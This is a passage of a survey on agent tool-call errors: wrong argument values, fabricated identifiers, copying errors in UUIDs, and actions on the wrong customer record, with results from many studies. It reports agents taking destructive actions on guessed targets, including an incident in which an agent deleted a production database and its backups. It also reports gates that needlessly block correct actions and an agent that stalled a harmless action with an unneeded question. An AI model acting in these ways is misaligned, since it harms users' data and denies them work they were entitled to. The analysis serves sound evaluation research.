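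Long chains of dependent changes are much harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked which item was now in one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine more cut off at the output limit. When the prompt gave the current contents instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly, so they could read the current state but often failed to work it out from the log.

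Rereading the record just before acting is therefore safer than inferring its contents from the history. But the old version remains in the context, and smaller models may still use it. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, stating the current value just before the question raised accuracy from 37.6% to 88.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 41.7% to 65.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A program supplied those current values. It is less clear whether it helps for the model to write out the state itself. In *Unable to Forget*, models that reason before answering beat their ordinary counterparts in only one of four comparisons, though these models date from 2025 or earlier. In Guo and colleagues' long logs, all of Claude Opus 4.8's completed answers traced the item backwards step by step. One answer followed the item correctly through its 210 most recent moves and then lost track of it. Six of the nine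 answers that hit the output limit had begun to track all 16 slots from the start, so writing out the whole state can also take too much output.

Dokme and Heck provide the closest measurement. Before each database search, five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote out everything the user currently wanted, and a program turned that into the query. The share of tasks completed rose from 27.2% to 32.8%, and to 36.3% when the prompt included ten worked examples. But this step corrected only 21% to 25% of the queries that would have been wrong, and it introduced errors into nearly half of those that would have been right.

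## How do wrong values get into tool arguments and database fields?

Most studies of tool use classify a wrong argument by how it looks in the call, and few record where the wrong value came from. As a result, a count of wrong account numbers usually doesn't separate numbers that belong to other customers, the only ones that could be retrieval errors, from numbers that belong to nobody.

### What the taxonomies count

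In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and the weather, and compared the models' calls with human-annotated correct sequences. They distinguish seven types of error. Four concern the call as a whole: too few calls, the same call repeated, an invented function name and an unreadable format. The other three concern arguments: an invented argument name, a value of the wrong type and an incorrect value.

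Only the error type "incorrect argument value" could include retrieval errors, and it also covers required arguments that the model left out. In one example, a user asks for jokes in the category "food", and GPT-3.5 fills in "workplace", which the user never mentioned. The model may have made the category up or taken it from a list of permitted categories, but the score is the same either way.

GPT-4 scored 0.94 on this type, where 1 means no errors, and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.62. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating error rates, because the formula divides errors by the number of steps a model was allowed, not by the number of calls it made. The models are also old now.

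Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, built a taxonomy from the logs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use. Three annotators labelled the failures they saw and revised the labels until they almost always agreed (a Cohen's kappa above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). They arrived at five categories:

- **Missing information:** the model leaves out an argument that the task needs.
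- **Redundant information:** it adds an argument that the user did not mention.
- **Hallucinated name:** it invents the name of an argument.
- **Task deviation:** the value does not fit the task, such as the wrong region, time or ID.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type, range or format.

In this taxonomy, task deviation is the only category likely to include retrieval errors, since another customer's account number would have a valid type and format. The table sorts the categories of both taxonomies by the four kinds of error defined at the start.

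| Error in the call | Could it be a retrieval error? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in the right form | Yes | Retrieval error, reference error or fabricated value |
| Extra argument that the user did not mention | Unlikely | Usually a fabricated value |
| Value of the wrong type or format | Rarely | Wrong format |
| Invented argument name | No | Wrong format |
| Missing argument | No | None of the four, since there is no value |
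| Invented function, repeated call or too few calls | No | None of the four |

Other taxonomies have the same gap. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) uses one category, "semantic parameter error", for both swapped identities and values with no basis in the context. *ToolCritic* (2025) separates errors in required arguments from errors in optional ones, but does not classify them by source. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of voice agents, gives each wrong call only one label and considers wrong values last. A call to the wrong tool with another customer's number would therefore count only as a wrong-tool error.

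Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that separate teams had arrived at overlapping categories of tool error. This agreement is good evidence that people can recognise the categories in a log, but errors in the same category can still have different causes.

### Which inputs lead to which errors

Xiong, Huang and colleagues then tested what triggers each failure. They took 600 runs from each of four models and repeated them once with each of 15 changes to the input: six to the tools' documentation, four to the user's request and five to the data that tools return. This gave 9,000 runs per model. The table shows how often four of the changes led to a task deviation.

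| Change to the input | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first value from the request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |
| State the wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
| Add information similar to the right values | 20.7% | 19.5% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Write field names in tool output with underscores | 18.8% | 19.3% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

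Removing a value from the request did the most damage. The resulting errors in that argument cannot be retrieval errors, because the request no longer stated the right value. The models tended to make one up. Albayaydh and colleagues describe another study in which models also filled a gap with something plausible instead of asking the user. Sometimes the removal did no harm because the rest of the request implied the value. For example, if a tool needs the code "ja", the model can still work it out from "Japanese language" in the request.

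The test with similar information comes closest to measuring retrieval errors. The underscores are a rough baseline, since they change only the style of the names. Compared with that baseline, the added information raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and by about 3 in ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. The decoys therefore had little effect, but there was only one for each right value, whereas the shop's list has seven wrong account numbers for each right one. The results also don't show whether the models used the decoys.

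Wrong data types also caused specification mismatches, in 20% to 24% of runs. The rate of invented argument names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, and they conclude that this error comes mainly from the model. More than half of the failed runs had multiple kinds of failure.

Newer models still sometimes invent field names. Ronacher (2026) reports in *Better Models*, a July blog post, that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields when they called a file-editing tool, which older Claude models had not done. The edits were usually correct. The tool rejected the calls and returned a message to retry, so this error is much less dangerous than a valid account number that belongs to someone else.

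### Recovering from a wrong value

A wrong value also tends to be harder to recover from than a wrong tool. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) stopped agents partway through their runs, added a faulty call and let the agents continue. The table shows the drop in task completion rate, in percentage points, for six of the nine models.

| Model | Wrong tool | Empty argument | Wrong value |
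|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 20.3 |

A wrong value did more harm than a wrong tool in every model except Llama-3.1 8B, though the difference was small in the three GPT models. The larger Qwen2.5 model recovered almost completely from a wrong tool or an empty argument, but it was hardly better than the smaller one at recovering from a wrong value.

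The likely reason is that calling the wrong tool usually returns something useless, while passing a wrong value can return a normal-looking answer. If the shop's agent looks up Nair's account instead of Moreno's, it gets the record of a real customer who is owed a refund. The researchers found that agents tended to trust such answers and carry on. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the study measures how well agents recover from these errors, not how often models make them.

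Several measurements from 2026 count errors that models made on their own. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios for agents, inaccurate values were the main fault in 223 of 360 records with argument errors. Wrong formats accounted for 35, wrong types for 31 and wrong names for 11. The system had the most trouble with optional arguments whose meaning was unclear, which suggests that few of the 223 were mix-ups between entities.

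Some models now leave out required arguments far more often than others. On the hardest tasks in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 left out a required argument 0.3 times per task, GPT-5.4 1.1 times and MiniMax-M2 13.4 times.

*Taxi* (2026) examined agents that search code for security flaws. The rate of wrong arguments ranged from 7 per 1,000 steps in Gemini 2.5 to 19 in Gemini 3. This category consists of paths to files that do not exist, which are fabricated values, and requests that fetch far too much text, which are not value errors. Even this recent count therefore contains no clear retrieval errors.

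### The right values in the wrong tool

Suppose the shop's agent has no refund tool but has `charge_customer(account_number, amount)`. An employee writes "Refund $35 to account 40718." Both values fit the tool's parameters, and a model may call the tool for that reason. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this tendency structural alignment bias in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*

In one paper's definition, a request and a tool are structurally aligned if each attribute in the request can validly fill exactly one of the tool's parameters, with nothing left over on either side. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The model calls the tool anyway, with the right title and country.

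Liu and colleagues built 5,050 such cases, in which no available tool could serve the request, so every call was an error. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with random tools, the models called the tool at most 0.16% of the time. When the request's attributes fitted the tool's parameters, the rate was between 10.5% and 41.9%. It rose to as much as 90.4% when the researchers added up to four parameters to the tools and matching values to the requests.

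To check that the fit caused the calls, a further test kept the requests the same but replaced one parameter of each tool with another that the request did not mention. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate of these calls from 53.4% to 23.2%. Model size made no consistent difference, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly worse than the 4-billion one. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before it answered cut its rate from 50.8% to 29.2% on a smaller sample.

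The researchers found that the models have two sets of attention connections with opposite effects. One set compares the user's goal with the tool's function and makes an unsuitable call less likely. The other matches attributes to parameters and makes the call more likely. In Qwen3-8B, doubling the strength of the first set reduced the call rate from 53% to zero, and removing the second set reduced it to 10%.

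Moderate changes to both sets lowered the model's rate on the original cases from 30.4% to 4.3%, even for tools not used to find the connections. An instruction to point out when no tool fits lowered it only to 19.9%. But adding a complete example of a correct refusal raised it to 63.7%, perhaps because the example contained another matching tool and request.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two very small models, which often called a tool just because the text mentioned something the tool could take as an argument. They also often chose the right tool but copied only part of a multi-word search term. That would be a serious error in the shop, because a search for "Alex" instead of "Alex Moreno" finds two customers.

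Structural alignment bias is not a binding error, since the account number and the amount can both belong to the right customer. In that case, a score for argument values alone would be perfect. But the bias shows that a good fit between value and parameter can outweigh what the user asked for. If models also choose between candidate values mainly by fit, they could pick the wrong account number from the shop's list, because all eight suit `account_number` equally well. Liu and colleagues did not test whether models choose values this way.

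### Identifiers that the model makes up

Users may ask about "the bonding station" when the database lists it only as S4. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory-data agent that had to match such names to identifiers. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model filled in BOND-1, an identifier that did not exist. The query returned no rows, which the agent interpreted as "no failures recorded". It reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

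Chethan then ran 72 requests through Qwen3-32B, using 12 tools and simulated data for six industries. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model fabricated 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. Most of the fabricated identifiers sounded right for the industry, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a station that presses tablets. Only 14 identifiers matched one in the schema, and three of those were right for a different industry's data. When the tools listed the valid identifiers, all 72 calls were correct. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the errors by itself.

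The paper is inconsistent about the consequences. In the text, 27 of the 31 fabricated identifiers led to empty results, but the table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31. The 43% figure is the same in both.

These errors are fabrications rather than retrieval errors, because the free-text tools never gave the model the pairing of "bonding station" with S4, so it had to guess. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how an agent performs when it can see the customer list, but a good guide to how one performs when it has to search for a customer without knowing how the database identifies people.

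*Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026) found the same behaviour across many models. The tools required a language code, and depending on the model, between 11.5% and 74.5% of the codes supplied were ones the tools supported for the text in question. For Komi-Zyrian, whose code is kpv, the models first tried kv, kom, kz and several others. Some of these are real codes for Komi in other standards, so a model can draw on something true that it learned in training and still supply the wrong value for the database.

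Treating an empty result as a finding seems to be less common in recent agents. In the shop, an agent would make this mistake if it looked up the invented account 46620, found nothing and told Moreno that no refund was due. In *Taxi*, DeepSeek had the highest rate, drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty lookup in 5.6 of every 1,000 steps, while Claude did so in none of its sampled steps. The rate may differ for agents that look for other kinds of information.

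### Values in the wrong field or the wrong record

An agent that turns e-mails or forms into database rows can also misplace values that it has read correctly. It might put Moreno's number in Whitfield's row, or in Moreno's row but under "previous account". In the grid that Dai and colleagues found, the first error has the wrong entity and the second has the wrong relation.

The words right before a value often don't show which record it belongs to, because they are the same in every record. "Account number:" comes before both 40718 and 40781, and only a name further up tells the two apart. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) studied this problem in a small, deliberately restricted model, using text that contained two records with the same cue word and different names. One layer had access only to nearby tokens and computed the keys that a second layer would use to look up a value.

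When the names were too far away for the first layer to reach, swapping them changed the right answer but left all the keys, values and the query unchanged. The model must then give both versions the same answer, so it cannot get both right. In another test, the researchers cut the connection to the name. Restoring the original keys repaired the lookup, but restoring the values did not, which means the model still had the right value but could no longer find it.

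Large language models have many layers that can carry a name further, so they have no such sharp limit. Still, the result suggests that a form with the customer's name at the top and the account number two pages later should be riskier than a table that repeats the name in every row. A developer can reduce that risk by repeating the name next to each value before the model reads the document.

Similar field names are another source of confusion, for rule-based programs as well as language models. *O-Funnel* (2026) describes one such program, which extracts records from documents whose layout keeps changing. If the program cannot find a field it needs, it searches the leftover values for ones of the right shape. If it finds several, it compares their typical contents and their neighbours but deliberately ignores the field names, because a decoy such as RELATED_ID often has the most similar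 name. A language model reading the same document would face the same decoy, but *O-Funnel* does not measure how often a model would choose it.

### Why long identifiers are a special case

A model writes an account number one token at a time, so it can find the right number and still copy it wrongly. Many databases use UUIDs, which are strings of 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* (2026), a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, cites a figure of 24 tokens for one UUID. If a model copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would copy the whole UUID correctly 97.6% of the time.

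Experiments suggest that repetition within a string causes copying errors. The essay instead attributes the errors to the randomness of identifiers, since language models learn to predict text and nobody can predict a UUID. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues found that frontier models copy random letters almost perfectly but often fail on strings with long runs of the same letter. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues repeated short blocks of four to ten tokens up to a length of 1,000 and then altered some tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

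Wen and colleagues attribute wrong values to the way transformers seem to copy text. The model finds an earlier place where the text matches what it has just written, and continues with whatever came next there. This works well when only one place matches, but when several do, the model can continue from the wrong one.

A user's report on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*, contains what looks like an example. The fourth group of a UUID was "abf5" and the last group ended in "ab1", but the model ended the last group with "abf5". After writing "ab", it seems to have continued from the earlier "ab", which was followed by "f5". The error made the UUID one character too long, so a format check would have caught it.

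Nearly identical identifiers are more dangerous because the wrong continuation can produce another real identifier. Suppose a tokenizer splits Moreno's number into "407" and "18", and Whitfield's into "407" and "81". After the model writes "407", both entries match the last token, and only the binding to Moreno favours "18". If the model writes "81", the refund goes to Whitfield.

When two identifiers share digits in the middle, a model can combine them into a number that belongs to neither record. For example, if the context contains order numbers 1184-5507-31 and 2290-5507-84, a model that starts copying the first and switches to the second after "5507" writes 1184-5507-84. Most taxonomies would call this a hallucinated value, although both parts came from the context and the model confused two records. So the rule that fabricated values are not retrieval errors is safe for short numbers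 but less so for long ones. Enouen and Galhotra's test with similar keys doesn't show how often this happens, because they shuffled the words within each key and asked for a separate seven-digit number.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *uuid swap*, by the software company BoundaryML, in which Claude Haiku processed 200 items with 100 different identifiers. It made 29 errors in one run and 68 in another when the identifiers were UUIDs, compared with 7 and 5 when they were integers. The errors include misspelled and dropped identifiers as well as wrong counts. Two runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the gap is large. Because UUIDs are random, the gap also suggests that identifier length matters in addition to repetition, at least for weaker models.

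Splitting a string into more tokens can also help. *StringLLM* (2024) found that models handled hash strings, which look much like UUIDs, better than ordinary text in string-processing tasks, because tokenizers cut hash strings into smaller pieces that preserve more detail about the characters.

Models can also miscopy long lists of short items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two models had to copy a sequence into a tool argument. One copied up to 420 items exactly but left out 50 to 200 items from longer sequences. The other copied up to 448 exactly but added as many as 475 to longer ones. The tool accepted the wrong lists without any sign of a problem. The sequences were highly repetitive, so a list of distinct account numbers should be easier to copy.

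Errors in short identifiers can be harder to catch, because a wrong value is more likely to belong to another record. A UUID with one wrong digit almost never does, so the lookup fails and the agent has a chance to notice. If a shop with 20,000 customers uses five-digit account numbers, one in five possible numbers belongs to a customer. If a developer replaces 100 UUIDs with the integers from 1 to 100, the model will probably make fewer mistakes, but every wrong integer in that range will match a real record.

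## How often does an agent use the right tool on the wrong record?

Published rates depend heavily on how many unclear requests the test contains and on whether the agent may ask a question before acting. Agents rarely act on the wrong record when the request and the tools clearly identify the right one, but in some tests where several records fit, they act on the wrong one in most runs.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 short tasks to count how often models call the right tool on the wrong entity. The tasks involve e-mail, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. In each task, the model reads an instruction and a list of candidate entities with their identifiers and details, then makes a single decision. The five models were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model attempted every task under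 each of six methods, for a total of 300 runs per method.

Four of the methods require the model to act immediately. The simplest gives it all the tools and entities, two shorten the list of tools, and one retrieves likely entities for the model to choose from. Under all four, the model chose the right tool every time but acted on the wrong entity in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Shortening the list of tools could hardly help, since the model was already choosing the right one. Retrieval didn't help either, because finding two people called Alex doesn't show which one the user means.

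### Where the 26% comes from

The plain method made 78 errors in 300 runs. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Type of request | Runs | Wrong entity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right entity depends on a date, version or particular event | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Nothing shows which entity the user means | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Two entities share a name, or one name appears in several systems | 65 | 13 | 20% |
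| Similar document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates, or only one plausible entity | 170 | 0 | 0% |

So 13 of the 60 tasks account for 65 of the 78 errors.

In the 25 truly ambiguous runs, such as one asking the model to delete "the old launch plan" when there are several, no action could have been right. The rules told the model to pick an entity anyway, so these runs don't measure how often an agent would guess if it were free to ask. With one of the tool filters, a model declined to act in two of the 25. Without these runs, the error rate is 53 in 275, or 19%.

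The requests that depend on dates and events are suspicious for a different reason. The models typically rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch when the answer key listed another launch event. Five models choosing at random would sometimes have picked the right event, but under the plain method none ever did, so they apparently all read the requests the same way, and differently from the researchers. The models may share a bias, or the wording may fit the internal meeting just as well. Excluding these tasks as well lowers the rate to 13 in 235, or 5.5%.

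Name collisions are the closest match to the shop's two Alexes. Their 20% failure rate is hard to interpret because it could come from one model failing every task or from every model failing the same fifth of the tasks.

The 170 runs without an error are the most relevant to binding, because many of the lists contained similar accounts or documents and the models still gave the right identifier every time. If the runs were independent, the true error rate on such tasks is probably below 2%. Retrieval errors therefore seem rare when the list is short and the request is clear. Most of the 78 errors look like reference errors.

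### What the gate costs

The other two methods put a gate between the model's choice and the tool. The gate gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. If e₁ is the best candidate and e₂ the runner-up, the agent may act only if

s(e₁) > τ and s(e₁) − s(e₂) > δ.

The gate blocks a match that scores below the threshold τ or beats the next-best match by less than the margin δ. The shop example below shows how this would work, using an invented threshold of 0.7, margin of 0.2 and set of scores.

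| Request | Moreno | Whitfield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund Alex Moreno" | 0.97 | 0.20 | The agent pays |
| "Refund Alex", after a message about Moreno | 0.82 | 0.71 | It asks, because the scores are too close |
| "Refund the customer who complained" | 0.45 | 0.10 | It asks, because the best score is too low |

The study prompted the model to compare the candidates and hold back when the evidence was weak. It didn't calculate scores like these, so the formula describes the idea behind the gate, not a calibrated program. One of the two gates also requires the model to record its evidence for each choice.

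Both gates reduced wrong-entity actions to zero, but task success fell from 74.0% under the plain method to 31.7% with the simpler gate and 26.0% with the gate that requires evidence. An agent that never acted would also take no wrong-entity actions, so that result means little without the task success rate.

In 300 runs, the simpler gate let the model act 95 times and blocked it 205 times. Only 25 of those 205 runs were ambiguous. The plain method made 78 errors in total, so the gate must have blocked at least 127 actions that the plain method got right.

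The paper nevertheless reports an "over-clarification" rate of 0%. It counts a question as unnecessary only if the task is in the category "unambiguous". That category excludes tasks with similar accounts or near-duplicate records, even though each has one right answer and the plain method always found it. The rate therefore omits any needless questions about those tasks.

The gate stopped a correct action in at least 127 of the 275 tasks that had a right answer, or 46%. It stopped 180 of these tasks (65%) in total, but up to 53 of those stops prevented an error.

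The gate looks better if a user can answer the agent. The test ends when the agent holds back, so 31.7% is the share of tasks finished without help. A short reply would probably complete many of the others. The gate stopped the agent about 2.6 times for every error it prevented, which seems worthwhile for refunds or deletions but excessive for opening a document. Suresh Babu and Indukuri grade each action by risk, but they don't report a gate that is stricter for dangerous actions.

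### Losing the record partway through

Agents usually take more than one action, and later instructions often refer to a record only as "it" or "that account". The same two researchers, Babu and Indukuri (2026), tested what happens over several steps in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*. In one of their workflows, the calendar contains four events called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one, then, without repeating "customer-facing", tells the agent to add a note to it, confirm who is attending, reschedule "that meeting" and finally cancel "it".

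In binding drift, the agent's first action is on the right record and a later one is on a different record. In error propagation, the first action is already on the wrong record and at least one later action is wrong too. No workflow counts as both, because the first action can't be on both the right record and the wrong one.

The test has 200 workflows, with 40 of each of these kinds:

- a recurring event, like the weekly meeting
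- a record with the same name as the right one, which appears partway through and has more detail
- a chain in which one step depends on an earlier one, such as e-mailing an account's owner
- a request that doesn't settle which record the user means
- three records with the same name, where the word that tells them apart disappears after the first step

The evaluation covered eight models, from Amazon's small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5. In 18% of the workflows that began on the right record, the agent later switched to a wrong one. In runs with at least three actions, 3% of the early actions and 28% of the third actions were on the wrong record.

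That is a steep rise, but it rests on 128 runs, or 16 per model if they were evenly spread. Some third actions may also be harder because the last request in a chain can be about a different entity, such as the account's owner. But most of the rise seems to come from the agent switching to a different record, since the error rate stayed below 9% when a program locked the agent to the record it had chosen first. We can't tell from the study whether the agent forgot the original record or reinterpreted "it" to mean another one.

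### Locking in a mistake

The lock eliminated drift, but it helps only if the agent's first choice is right. To see what happens when that choice is wrong, Babu and Indukuri added an entry to the agent's history that named the wrong record as the one it had already identified. They left out the ambiguous workflows, so each row of the table covers 1,280 runs.

| Defence | Wrong-record actions | Unnecessary questions | Workflows completed correctly |
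|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock on the first choice | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| The same model rereads the request | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Nova Micro rereads the request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| A program that knows the right record | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. As the researchers acknowledge, some increase was inevitable because they had set the lock to the wrong record. The size of the increase shows how often agents would otherwise have avoided the planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 made 52 wrong actions without the lock and 442 with it.

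In the chains, the lock raised wrong actions from 61 to 1,011. One chain begins with a request for the "Northwind Global" account, but the planted record is "Northwind Labs". An agent that sees the names differ can follow the request, unless the lock prevents it. The prompt also told all agents not to "silently switch to a different entity", which probably made them stick to the planted record more than they normally would.

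Rereading the user's original request before each action worked much better. A second model call receives the request and the list of candidate records, but not the history. If it picks a different record than the agent did, a program substitutes the second call's choice. The planted error can't affect this call because it isn't in the call's input.

When Nova Micro acted as the agent with a planted error in its history, it took 208 wrong actions. When a second call to Nova Micro checked each action, only one wrong action remained. The model could nearly always find the right record from a clean copy of the request, so its mistakes came from the history.

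The re-check prevented wrong actions, but the agent also asked 2,056 unnecessary questions instead of 743 and completed slightly fewer workflows. It may ask more questions because a corrected record contradicts the planted one, which is still in the history, and the agent asks about the conflict at the next step. The researchers concede that asking may then be reasonable, in which case those questions should not be called unnecessary.

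Even the program that had the right record led to more questions and fewer completed workflows, partly because it always restored the main record, such as the account, including when a step needed the account's owner.

### What the two tests measure

Both tests use invented data and come from the same two researchers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as error rates for agents in real use. The test workflows have at most eight steps, while the researchers estimate that real ones have 15 to 50.

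Both also score only the record in the final call. They provide good evidence of reference errors and of earlier mistakes carried forward, but don't separate out retrieval errors. Neither measures the models' internals, so they provide little evidence about binding IDs or lookup pointers.

The single-action test forbade questions. The drift test helps with this weakness by letting agents ask at any step of a workflow. Even so, in 320 runs where nothing settled which record the user meant, agents without a lock took 571 actions on a record they had guessed.

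### Agents that guess

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent study, found the same behavior. It covered 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. For each task, the researchers kept the system and the correct action fixed and worded the request in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and agent software, which could act without approval but were free to ask.

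The table covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

| What changed in the request | Wrong target in the clearest or safest version | Wrong target in the vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly it identifies the target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| How clearly it states the action | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| How much damage a mistake could do | 37.3% | 37.6% |

The last row is worrying because the agents were no more careful about the target when a mistake would affect a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

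The 75.1% needs careful interpretation, partly because the vaguest version of the request fits several objects but the answer key accepts only one, so most guesses are bound to be wrong. Over all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the rate was between 13.1% and 31.8%, depending on the model and software. The definition is also broader than Suresh Babu and Indukuri's, since it doesn't require the agent to have chosen the right operation.

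Both the model and the software around it affected how often an agent asked the user a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an easier way to ask.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. A missing target gives them something definite to ask about. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also reports that agents carried out ambiguous requests, some possibly irreversible, without mentioning the ambiguity, and that one agent blocked a harmless action by asking an unnecessary question.

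### What error analyses of τ-bench leave out

In the τ-bench test, one model plays a customer-service agent for a retailer or an airline, and another plays the customer. The retail database has 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent passes if it handles the customer's problem correctly.

Existing error analyses of τ-bench don't show how often an agent changes the wrong customer's record. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, analysed the failures of four open-weight Qwen models using these categories:

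- breaking the company's rules
- picking the wrong information out of a complex tool result
- misreading the context or making something up
- leaving the task unfinished

A refund to the wrong Alex could count as either wrong information or misread context. Broken rules and misread context were major problems for all four models, but neither category separates wrong-record errors from other mistakes.

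Some newer benchmarks do label wrong-record errors separately. *CTBench* (2026), which covers faults in telecom networks, has a label for diagnoses that identify the right kind of fault but blame the wrong device or other object. If the kind of fault is also wrong, the benchmark records only that mistake, so the label misses some wrong devices. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, separates acting on an unclear reference from selecting an item that conflicts with the request. This is close to the distinction between guessing what the user means and choosing wrongly when the meaning is clear. *RITE* (2026) covers unnoticed errors in shopping agents' work, including replacing the intended entity with a similar real one.

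A label for an error only helps if agents can make that error in the test. In τ-bench's retail data, the agent often finds an account by name and zip code, and no two customers share both.

### Two customers with the same name

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second customer to each of 87 retail tasks, with the same name and zip code as the first but a different street and different orders. The search tool in τ-bench returns only the first match, so the order of the records in the database determines which customer the agent sees.

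When the added customer came first, 13 models changed that person's records or used that person's payment method in 23.2% of 1,131 conversations. In most of these cases, the model never questioned whether it had the right account. The models also revealed some of the added customer's data in 92.7% of conversations. Neither error occurred when the real customer came first.

This wrong-target action wasn't a binding failure, because the agent never saw the right account and so couldn't have confused the two identifiers. Its one clue was that the account it saw contained none of the orders the customer was asking about.

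Current models make the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. When the search returned both accounts, neither model changed the wrong one in any of 40 conversations. Both models completed few tasks with either kind of search result, mostly because they waited for an e-mail address that the simulated customer didn't have. For the 13 other models, showing both accounts lowered the rate of wrong-account changes from 23.2% to 7.6%.

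In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied only what the search showed. A typical request was to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations were under that name. The table shows how often the agent went ahead without asking.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only reservation that exists | 80% | 96–100% |
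| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

An agent that cancels without asking may still cancel the right reservation, but only by chance. The earlier models often ignored the search's count of reservations, even though most could report it correctly when asked. When the count included the second reservation, the three newest models always opened it and then never cancelled either one without asking. They still failed to ask when the search results gave no sign of the second reservation.

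Zhao and colleagues prove that no gate of the kind described above can fix that. Suppose everything the agent can read is the same whether the shop has one Alex or two. The agent chooses each step from what it has read so far, so before it asks a question, it is equally likely to pay in both cases. A gate or re-check that reads the same material can't distinguish the cases either, so if it lowers the chance of payment by 30 percentage points when there are two Alexes, it does the same when there is only one. The margin rule doesn't help because there is no runner-up in view to compare with.

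The retail test supports this. When the researchers added an instruction to ask whenever a description fits more than one record, the number of conversations in which an agent changed the wrong account without questioning it fell only from 211 to 189.

Search tools like τ-bench's seem to be rare. Among 418 lookup tools from agent software and benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues found only four that clearly return just the first of several matching records. Outside benchmarks, about two in five of the tools that limit their results don't indicate that more exist, but nearly all of those return at least ten records, so two customers called Alex would normally both appear. The 23.2% rate therefore applies to one bad search tool, and an agent in an ordinary shop would more often have the easier task of choosing between two accounts it can see.

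## Does the model hold the right pairing when it answers wrongly?

Suppose an agent can see the accounts of Alex Moreno and Alex Whitfield, correctly understands that the request is about Moreno, and still sends Whitfield's number. The log doesn't show whether the model had lost Moreno's number by then or still had it in its vectors. If the model has lost the pairing, it has to read it again, but if the pairing is still in its vectors, software might be able to correct the model.

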